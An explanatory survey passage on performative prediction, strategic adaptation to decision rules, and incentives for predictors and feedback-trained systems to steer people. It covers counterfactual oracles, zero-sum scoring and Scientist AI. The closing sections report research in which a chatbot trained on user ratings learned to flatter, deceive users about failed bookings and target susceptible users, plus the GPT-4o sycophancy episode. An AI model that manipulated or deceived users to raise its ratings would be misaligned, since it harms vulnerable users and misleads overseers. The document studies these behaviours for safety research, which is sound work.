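Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that makes a decision after someone has changed its environment, for instance by fixing the value of one variable. The agent knows what the change was but can't retrain. Its *regret* is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision. They prove that if an agent has low regret under every such change, and under random mixtures of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

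A hypothetical lending agent shows how decisions can reveal causes. The agent earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it should lend if the chance of repayment is above 50%. If somebody gives every applicant large savings and the agent lends, we learn only that the chance is now above 50%. To find the exact figure, we can ask what the agent would do if applicants got the savings with probability $q$ and were otherwise certain to default. If it stops lending when $q$ falls below 0.625, the chance of repayment with large savings is 0.5/0.625, or 80%. If we repeat this with small savings and the agent stops at 0.833, the chance is 60%. Having large rather than small savings therefore raises the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points.

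An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. If it can lose up to 0.05 per applicant, it might stop anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the estimate of 80% could range from 76% to 84%. An error of that size could hide a weak causal effect.

The theorem implies that the agent's decisions carry the same information as a graph, not that the agent contains anything resembling one. It also limits what training can achieve. The software company's records fit two opposite graphs, so no method of training on those records alone could produce an agent that copes with every change.

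The theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, such as a lending rule that changes applicants. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. Their agent pursues goals that consist of up to $n$ steps, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Offering it a choice between two incompatible goals reveals which one is easier to achieve. From enough of these choices, we can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

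$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 50% and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the limit rises only to 14 points. We can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from the decisions of an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action. This suggests that a recommender has to learn how articles change readers if it plans months ahead, but not if it only optimizes for the next click. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to recommenders, though, because it assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, and readers' interests are hidden.

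| | What the solver must do | What we can extract | A main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Find a rule that improves the average outcome whenever one exists | The direction of each arrow in a known skeleton | No hidden common causes |
| Richens and Everitt | Decide well after any change to the environment | The graph and its probabilities | Decisions don't affect the environment |
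| Richens and colleagues | Achieve long sequences of goals | The probable results of each action | The agent sees the whole state |

Like Miller and colleagues' theorem, the two newer theorems apply only to solvers that succeed in a huge range of cases, so a bank choosing among a few rules needs much less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes will have learned a less complete causal model.

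Their theorem may also help safety researchers whose methods require a causal graph, since it might be possible to extract one from a capable agent. So far they have extracted graphs only in simulation, for 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each.

### When people act on hidden causes

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object to sorting recorded features into causal and non-causal ones. People often can't change a feature directly. For example, a student can't choose her exam score, but she can study or pay somebody to sit the exam for her. Both would raise the score, but only studying would make her a better student. A university that sees only the score can't tell whether a higher score is a causal change.

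The average effect of a higher score depends on how people got it. Suppose that studying enough to gain 10 points on an exam also adds 5 points to a student's later marks, while gaining those 10 points by hiring an imposter adds nothing. If 70% of the students who gain 10 points studied and the rest hired imposters, their later marks rise by 3.5 points on average. If a stricter admission rule leads more of them to hire imposters and only 40% study, the average rise is 2 points.

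Xie and colleagues model the choice between honest effort and faking. Honest effort makes an unqualified person qualified with probability $q$, and the decision-maker catches a faker with probability $\varepsilon$. The model doesn't need a graph of the features, but $q$ is still a causal effect. To estimate it, they suggest auditing everybody so strictly that nobody can fake, then counting how many become qualified. If the qualified share rises from 40% to 58%, then out of every 100 people, 18 of the 60 who were unqualified became qualified, so $q$ is 0.3. They acknowledge that such experiments are expensive.

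Their objection is a good reason to ask what people did to change a feature before labelling it causal or non-causal, but it doesn't justify doing without causal knowledge. The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example already avoids the problem by considering what an hour of studying or cheating does, and a causal graph could include those activities too.

### Publishing a rule as an experiment

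A decision-maker that lacks causal knowledge can get some by changing its rule and watching what happens. Shavit and colleagues propose the following procedure for finding the rule that improves people's outcomes most:

1. Publish a rule that rewards nothing, and record the average outcome.
2. For each visible feature, publish a rule that rewards only that feature, and record how much the average outcome changes.
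3. Weight each feature in proportion to the change it produced.

With ten features, this takes 11 trials, which can run at the same time on different groups. The decision-maker doesn't need to know what actions people can take or which of their features are hidden.

In one example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. People who buy a car drive more carefully to protect it, which adds 2 to their safety, though owning a car doesn't itself prevent accidents. Having a motorcycle licence adds 1 because riders understand other riders better, but learning to ride also makes people more reckless, which takes away 2.

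If the insurer rewards each feature in turn by the same amount, safety changes by +2 for the car, 0 for the minivan and −1 for the licence. The best rule in this model rewards owning a car and penalises having a licence. An insurer that rewarded only causal features would reduce safety, because it would reward the licence, the only visible feature that directly makes driving safer. To improve outcomes, the insurer needs to know the effect of rewarding a feature, which can differ from the effect of the feature itself.

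A bank may not want to ignore most of a customer's data for the sake of an experiment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary retraining can be enough. In the paper's example, a university's successful students had good school grades and parents who arrived on visiting day in expensive cars. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them. The cars then stop predicting success, and the next retraining gives them less weight. Rewarding grades leads students to work harder and do well, which confirms that grades matter.

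Bechavod and colleagues proved that repeated retraining eventually finds the true effect of every feature in a simple linear model, given a suitable way of choosing between rules that fit the data equally well. They assume that people really change their features. If students cheat in exams instead of studying, their later success doesn't change, and a university can't learn whether knowing the material would have helped. The university's records must also contain everything that systematically affects success.

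### One feature under two rules

Records usually omit some relevant factors. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows how a decision-maker can still recover the effect of a feature by treating its own decision rule as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes a suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

Suppose a bank rewards savings, and each extra unit of savings causes the share of a loan that a customer repays to rise by 2 percentage points. Half of the customers have wealthy families who help them repay, but the bank doesn't record this. The bank starts with a small reward for saving and later switches to a large one, which leads every customer to save 4 more units.

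| | Wealthy families | Other families | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings with the small reward | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Share repaid with the small reward | 84% | 42% | 63% |
| Savings with the large reward | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Share repaid with the large reward | 92% | 50% | 71% |

If the bank compares customers under the small reward, those with 6 more units of savings repay 42 points more, or 7 points per unit. Most of this difference comes from family wealth. The bank can instead compare the averages under its two rules:

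$$\frac{71 - 63}{13 - 9} = 2$$

This estimate equals the true effect. Family wealth does not bias it because each rule applied to the same mix of families. If the bank had rewarded account activity, which has no effect on repayment, the average share repaid would have stayed at 63% and the estimate would have been 0. With more features, the bank needs at least one more rule than it has features, and the rules must weight the features differently enough to separate their effects.

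The method gives the wrong answer if anything else changes along with the rule. If the economy improved between the two periods and added 4 points to repayment, the estimate would be 12/4, or 3. The bank can avoid this error by assigning the two rules to customers at random during the same period.

Random assignment doesn't help if the large reward also teaches customers to budget and the budgeting adds the 4 points. The bank would correctly find that the large reward raises repayment by 12 points, but it would attribute too much of that increase to savings. Harris and colleagues point out that their method fails for this reason in Shavit and colleagues' model, where people can change hidden features that affect the outcome. Shavit and colleagues' trials still find the best rule because they measure the whole effect of each reward.

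Harris and colleagues tested their method on data based on the records of 1,000 real students. They simulated how students would respond to admission rules and assumed that SAT scores had no effect on college grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that a 100-point increase in SAT score raised grades by about 0.05 points, while their method converged on the true effect of zero. They warn that anyone using the estimates in a real setting should first check what people know about the rule and how they respond to it.

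### What trials cost the people in them

Testing a decision rule affects the people subject to it. Harris and colleagues assume that the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, so tripling a reward triples people's effort and makes the burden nine times as great. If the rewarded feature turns out not to affect outcomes, that effort does not improve them. A trial can also make outcomes worse, as when the insurer rewards motorcycle licences and its customers become more dangerous drivers.

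Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest keeping the differences between them small. But the decision-maker learns less from small differences. Under their error bound, halving the spread of the random weights requires 16 times as many people for an equally accurate estimate.

Shavit and colleagues warn that decisions become much less accurate during the trials. Each round must also last until the outcomes are known, so the approach suits short loans better than predictions of a whole career. Shavit and colleagues assume that new people arrive in every round. If existing customers return instead and expect the rule to change again next month, they have less reason to build up savings, so a short trial could underestimate the effect of a permanent rule.

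### Does it pay to use only causal features?

A lender that has identified the causal features could drop all the others. Horowitz and Rosenfeld showed that adaptation then produces only covariate shift, but this requires the causal features to be independent of the hidden causes, a condition that is easy to overlook. In the savings example, savings are causal but correlated with family wealth. A model trained under the small reward would predict repayment of 7% per unit of savings. Under the large reward, it would predict that customers without wealthy families repay 70%, when they actually repay 50%. To forecast the response, the bank needs to know that the causal effect is 2 points, not just that savings are a cause.

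Even when the condition holds, non-causal features may contain useful information about hidden causes. Suppose all applicants have the same income, and half have family support that the bank can't see. Supported applicants repay 90% of the time and the others 50%. At first, only supported applicants have a training certificate, which doesn't itself affect repayment. The table gives each model's average log loss, a penalty that grows rapidly with confidence in a wrong forecast.

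| Model trained on the old records | Before anyone adapts | After everyone gets the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Income and certificate | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dropping the certificate worsens the bank's predictions by 0.10 at first, but improves them by 0.15 if everyone games it. The bank breaks even when about 40% of unsupported applicants have obtained the certificate. Below that share, it predicts better if it keeps using the certificate.

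Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. A model that uses only causal features has bounded loss however people adapt, but it can't use what the other features reveal about hidden causes. A model that uses every feature has unbounded loss, because gaming can make its most confident forecasts wrong. This comparison applies to models trained before people adapt. If a bank retrained its model after everyone had the certificate, the model would learn to ignore it.

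Causal features have a larger advantage in cases like the earlier income example, where everyone whose repayment is uncertain can reach the lender's threshold and the lender makes no mistakes. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, the best rule gave less weight to the non-causal feature as people became willing to spend more, and eventually ignored it. When people spent more than the designer had planned for, a rule using all features lost accuracy, while the causal rule remained accurate.

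Horowitz and Rosenfeld take a middle course. Their method keeps all the features, predicts how people will change them, and learns from each round of retraining how labels change in response. They tested it on real card fraud and spam data, with simulated responses.

| What the method anticipates | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Changes in features | 78.4% | 84.0% |
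| Changes in features and labels | 87.8% | 92.7% |

In the spam data, the researchers made one causal feature helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The method that assumed only features would change encouraged too much of it, which turned 7.2% of all cases from positive to negative. The method's own estimate of its accuracy was 91.2%, but its true accuracy was 84.0%.

Their full method requires knowing which features are causal, but accuracy fell only slowly when the researchers mislabelled some features. It fell quickly when they removed the same features instead. A lender that is unsure whether a feature is causal may therefore do better to keep it and risk a wrong label, at least if people respond as they did in these simulations.

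Fairness is another reason, besides accuracy, to prefer causal features. Harris and colleagues consider two applicants who are alike in everything that affects the outcome, but one can more easily raise a test score that has no effect on it. A rule that rewards the score can assess them arbitrarily far apart, while a rule whose weights equal the true causal effects treats them alike.

### When applicants gain as well

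More accurate predictions can make people worse off. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's card fraud test, their most accurate method improved the label in a net 12% of cases. But average welfare (which they define as the value of the decision minus the cost of adapting) was −0.65, compared with 0.25 when the classifier ignored adaptation.

That measure leaves out what happens later to borrowers who default. Góis and colleagues include these outcomes when they compare a bank that ignores applicants' adaptation with one that anticipates it and sets a stricter rule. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the stricter rule makes applicants worse off in the short term. In the long term, some of them avoid a default that would have hurt them.

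Suppose a loan is worth 3 to each of 100 applicants, and the stricter rule has these effects:

- Twenty people who would have gamed the old rule and defaulted now improve and repay.
- Ten people who would have gamed it and defaulted no longer get a loan.
- All the applicants together spend 40 more on adapting.

The group loses 40 in extra effort and 30 in loans, and avoids 30 defaults. It gains overall if each default would have harmed the borrower by more than 70/30, or about 2.3. Applicants can therefore be better off on average with the stricter bank even if the harm from a default is smaller than the value of the loan.

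If the stricter rule led nobody to improve, the same calculation would be much less favourable. If all 30 would-be defaulters were refused instead and the extra effort stayed the same, the harm from a default would have to exceed 130/30, or about 4.3, before applicants gained. To tell which case it is in, the bank needs to know whether its rule makes people better borrowers.

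## Whether a predictor should gain from changing what it predicts

A bank that knows how its rule changes borrowers can use that knowledge to help them or to make them easier to predict. A search for the performatively optimal model rewards lower loss equally whether it comes from learning to predict borrowers better or from steering them. Safety researchers treat any reward for steering as a hazard, since a capable system might make people predictable in ways that harm them. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives death as the worst case, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

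Changing the outcome can also be the purpose of a prediction, as with a collision warning that makes the driver brake. But if the warning device is rewarded for accuracy, every crash it prevents counts as an error. A designer who wants fewer crashes has to reward the device for reducing them, or judge its forecasts by what would have happened without the warnings.

### How far a firm can move people

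Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm could change its users by changing its model:

$$P = \sup_f \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\right]$$

Here $z(u)$ is a user's current data, and $z_f(u)$ is what it would be if the firm switched to model $f$. The firm's power is the average size of the change in users' data under the model that makes this average largest. For a video site, $z$ might be the hours per week that a viewer spends on extreme political videos. If a new ranking would make half the viewers watch two hours more and the other half two hours less, average viewing would stay the same, but the site's power would be at least 2.

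Power limits what a firm can gain by steering. If a firm fits its current data, its loss will be at most $4LP$ above the lowest it could achieve, where $P$ is its power and $L$ is the most that the loss changes per unit change in the data. If the ticket website, whose concerts sell out with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$, now announces 0.6, the biggest change it could cause is to cut sell-outs from 60% to 30% by announcing 0, so its power is 0.3. With $L = 1$, the limit is 1.2, but the website can actually gain only 0.04. A firm with low power therefore has little to gain from steering, but a firm with high power may also have little to gain.

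How much a predictor can steer people depends partly on its market power. A lender with no competitors can get applicants to spend up to the full value of a loan on raising their scores, so the lender in the earlier example could raise its bar from 10 to 13 when a loan was worth 3 and each point cost 1. If applicants could get something worth 2 elsewhere, they would spend at most 1 on this loan, and the lender's most accurate bar would be 11. Personalised rules give a firm the most power, because it can demand as much from each applicant as that person is willing to do.

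Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and applicants go to whichever has the lower bar. The lenders undercut each other until a lower bar would lose money. If one of them then raises its bar, applicants go to the other and nobody's behaviour changes, so Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner find that each lender's power is zero. But the undercutting stops only when half of all borrowers default, because in their model a lender earns as much from a good borrower as it loses on a bad one.

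Competition also makes forecasters more honest. Suppose several ticket websites forecast the same concerts, and fans respond to the average forecast. Each website announces the forecast that minimises its own error, given the others' forecasts.

| Number of websites | Forecast each one announces | Concerts that sell out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Very many | 60% | 60% |

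When there are many websites, each has too little influence on the outcome to gain by steering it, and the forecast approaches the performatively stable one. If the websites colluded, they would all go back to announcing 100%.

Real platforms have measurable power. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner cite a study of search advertising in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 21% of the second slot's average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In online experiments, consistently ranking the top result lower could divert up to 66% of its traffic, so Google could influence about 30% of a rival's traffic under some assumptions about where the rival's visitors come from. Such a figure doesn't establish harm, but Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest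 using it to decide which markets to investigate.

A firm can gain even more if it shows people one model and uses another. The ticket website could tell fans that a concert will certainly sell out while privately forecasting 80%, the true probability once fans have heard that claim. Its error would be 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the best forecast it could both publish and use. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove that such deception can give an institution a lower loss than any openly deployed model. They also find that an institution's self-imposed limits, such as those that protect its reputation, are not enough to protect users, and they call for regulation.

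### Why an honest forecast rarely scores best

Under a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. This is enough to keep weather forecasters honest, because they can't change the weather. Oesterheld and colleagues consider forecasts that affect events, and count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once she has announced it. They show that proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts in this setting.

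A small departure from an honest forecast adds very little error, and its effect on events can reduce the error by more. If the ticket website raises its forecast from 0.60 to 0.61, the worse fit adds 0.0001 to its error, but the extra sell-outs reduce it by 0.0011. An honest forecast scores best only if shifting the odds slightly in either direction wouldn't improve the score, which would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a broad class of randomly drawn smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is completely certain about some outcome.

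They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, if $f(p)$ is the true probability after announcing $p$, then

$$|p - f(p)| \le L_f \left|p - \tfrac12\right|$$

where $L_f$ is the most that the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. For the website $L_f$ is 0.5, so the error can't exceed 0.25. Its best-scoring forecast of 1 is wrong by 0.2. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses, the best-scoring forecasts were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities.

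For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The stakes have to grow exponentially with the forecast $p$, as $e^{Kp}$, and the error is then at most $L_f/K$. With $K = 50$, the website's best-scoring forecast is 0.62, after which 61% of concerts sell out. But this rule penalizes a small mistake near a forecast of two thirds about 4,200 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half, so a system trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that guarantees such small errors has this problem.

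With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Roughly, the forecaster can misreport in one direction to move the odds in another. Raising the stakes increases her gain from moving the odds as fast as it increases the penalty for misreporting.

Even an honest predictor can also have a choice about which future its forecast brings about. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability of a run would match the forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09. The AI gets the lowest expected error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, even though the probability of a run is then only about 95%.

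### Scoring forecasters against each other

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by never training a system on the effects of its forecasts. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise anyway:

1. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to during training.
2. Other selection pressures might favour steering, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
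3. A model trained only on historical data might start to steer once it is deployed where it knows that its forecasts have effects.
4. Developers might create powerful models by some method other than the gradual updates used today.

One way to limit a forecast's influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. But the forecasts then influence which action people choose, which creates a new problem. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed, and the chance of success is 0.5 under plan A and 0.25 under plan B. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

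If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks plan A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it says that plan A has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker picks plan B and doesn't discover the lie, because plan A is never tried. Plan B's likely failure is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each plan. If both forecasters lie about plan A, either can do better by telling the truth, since the decision-maker will then pick plan A and the honest forecaster will score 0.22 more than the other. Neither gains from a more predictable plan, because that raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best plan and gets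 honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Zero-sum training prevented this and also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, though in the simulation zero-sum training also worked when their forecasts differed somewhat. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that she won't enjoy her lunch could still lead her to order something cheap.

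### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A *counterfactual oracle* forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the original design, from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and only those occasions count towards the oracle's reward. An influence diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows that this removes the incentive to steer events, because what happens in the actual world no longer affects the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning.

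This suits the collision warning, because the device can correctly report that there will be a crash if nobody reads the warning, and it isn't penalized when the driver brakes. It works less well for other questions, such as the company profits that the oracle predicted in an experiment from the 2017 paper. Those forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. When a forecast was published, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the oracle learns to forecast 6, and the company then makes 7.8. An investor would be better served by a forecast of 10.5, the only one that comes true once published.

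*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it. A forecast can instead allow for its own effects, but there are usually several such forecasts, and the paper points out that choosing among them is itself an act.

### Training without a signal from outcomes

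*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that models its own influence but has no stake in it. The system, called Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true given a fixed set of data. The data would separate facts, such as measurements, from claims, each recorded as something a particular person said. This should lead the system to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

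*Consequence-invariant* training would never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This would rule out choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they did after release. The predictor would still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, by treating the release of an answer as an intervention.

Formally, consequence-invariant training must behave the same way before and after a swap of future events that looked equally likely in advance, such as heads and tails. A training process that favoured a predictor for making heads more common would fail this requirement, because the swap would change which predictor it favoured.

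A separate program decides which answers to release. When any one of several forecasts would come true if released, as in the bank example, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one that makes harm least likely. It also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

Bengio and colleagues then limit the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would cause too much harm despite these checks:

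$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

When randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar loss, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines once we assume that $C$ has a limit, but nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 10,000 of them to cause mass harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this figure is only illustrative, because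 it treats the mistakes as independent. A predictor that generally underestimates the harm of flattery could make thousands of these mistakes for that one reason.

They argue that $C$ is small because training contains no signal favouring dangerous predictors. This argument is more convincing for a single training run than for a series. Records of what happened after release may enter the data for the next version, and a company might keep the versions that proved most profitable. It would then be selecting predictors for their consequences, which is the second of Hudson's four routes.

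The argument also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. It only partly addresses the possibility that a model contains knowledge it can't express in words. Some components, including the one that separates facts from claims, exist only as lists of requirements.

### What the remedies would do about the bank run

The bank example shows how much these approaches differ. The table assumes that the chance of a run would be 30% if nobody read a forecast.

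| How the newspaper's AI chooses its forecast | Forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error after publication | 100% | 95% |
| Retraining, starting from 61% | 90% | 90% |
| Retraining, starting from 59% | 10% | 10% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 25% |
| Least harmful forecast that comes true | 10% | 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods that lead to stable forecasts, such as retraining, because such forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose among them to serve a goal. Using these methods rules out the worst row of the table, but a difference of two percentage points in the first forecast then decides whether the bank probably survives or probably fails. With a forecast of 90%, the newspaper would also be in the echo chamber that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, since runs would happen as often as it predicted.

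Competition among many forecasters has the same weakness. If all the other newspapers announce 90%, a small one that announces 10% won't calm anybody and will be wrong. Hudson's scoring avoids this problem when one person is choosing between known plans, but here thousands of savers decide separately whether to withdraw their money.

The counterfactual oracle does not account for its influence, yet its forecast still lowers the chance of a run from 30% to 25%. This change is welcome, but the oracle's design does not ensure that its influence will be beneficial. Similarly, on the simulated news site, even random recommendations changed readers' interests.

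The approach of Bengio and colleagues handles this case best, by steering the outcome. The predictor works out which forecasts would come true, and the separate program deliberately picks the one that keeps the bank safest. The program chooses by a rule that people can inspect, and accuracy plays no part in the choice. This is better than rewarding a predictor for accuracy and hoping that the most predictable future is a good one. But someone still has to specify which outcomes count as harmful, which Bengio and colleagues call a "very difficult normative question" and leave to the system's designers.

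## Systems trained on feedback from people they influence

Developers often train recommenders and chatbots on users' clicks and ratings. This lets users define a good outcome, so developers do not have to specify which outcomes are harmful. But if a system can change what people click on or how they rate it, it can also raise its score that way.

### Recommenders that shift tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are represented as angles on a circle. All users start with tastes near 130°. By design, they choose more predictably when their tastes are near 80°, and even more predictably near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their tastes towards either angle. Users' tastes also drift towards those that suit the items they expect to see.

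One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the long run. The table gives scores for the items users chose, judged by their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
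| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle, where their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The researchers trained the penalised versions on all three scores at once, which kept users much closer to both baselines. They describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% for the long-run recommender, which a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to consider slight.

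A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model on past recommendations and choices to predict how tastes would shift under a new recommender. The predictions ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the manipulative one's score. When the researchers trained recommenders on the predicted users and added up the three scores, the unpenalised recommender had a predicted total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36, while the penalised one had a predicted total of 15.15 and a true total of 15.52. An audit like this could identify the safer of two systems and still badly understate how much the other one shifts people's tastes.

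The researchers built the incentive into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real recommenders behave this way. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used real people and their own Twitter feeds. It re-ranked the feeds by the values users reported or set with controls, and compared the result with Twitter's engagement-based order. Across 228 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Ignoring ties, both rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor record of what these users say they value. The comparison doesn't test whether the engagement-based feed had changed their values.

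### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models also played the users, in most cases a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The model already had safety training, yet within a few rounds it learned to:

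- encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if they rated encouragement highly
- tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed
- play down the risks of a harmful act that a user was considering, because users who went ahead gave later replies better ratings
- agree with users' political views, however extreme

In the first setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background descriptions that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved properly with everyone else. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. Because the two groups reward different replies, a model that can tell them apart scores higher than one that treats everyone alike.

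Harm this concentrated is hard to find. If a model mistreats only 2% of users, a random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language don't include such users, and a model trained with a user population containing 2% of them scored no worse on those tests than the original model.

Those conversations were only one reply long, so the model could earn high ratings without changing anybody's tastes, just by identifying the people who rewarded bad advice. Training each action only on its immediate reward stopped models from writing trivial tests for their own code, but it wouldn't help here because the immediate reward is what's wrong. The case of the user considering a harmful act is different because the model earns reward by changing what the user does next. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

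Two remedies did less than the researchers had hoped. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful encouragement, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The other remedy used a second model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

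All the users in the study were simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But targeting requires only that a few people reward harmful replies and give some sign of who they are, so it could occur even if typical users don't resemble the simulated ones.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

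OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't report what would have happened if the ratings had been the only change, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy they caused.

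User approval also affected the decision to launch. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the model had been trained to earn those ratings. The trial was therefore a weak check, because both the training and the trial would reward flattery. OpenAI says that launching was the wrong call and that it will now let testers' doubts block a release.

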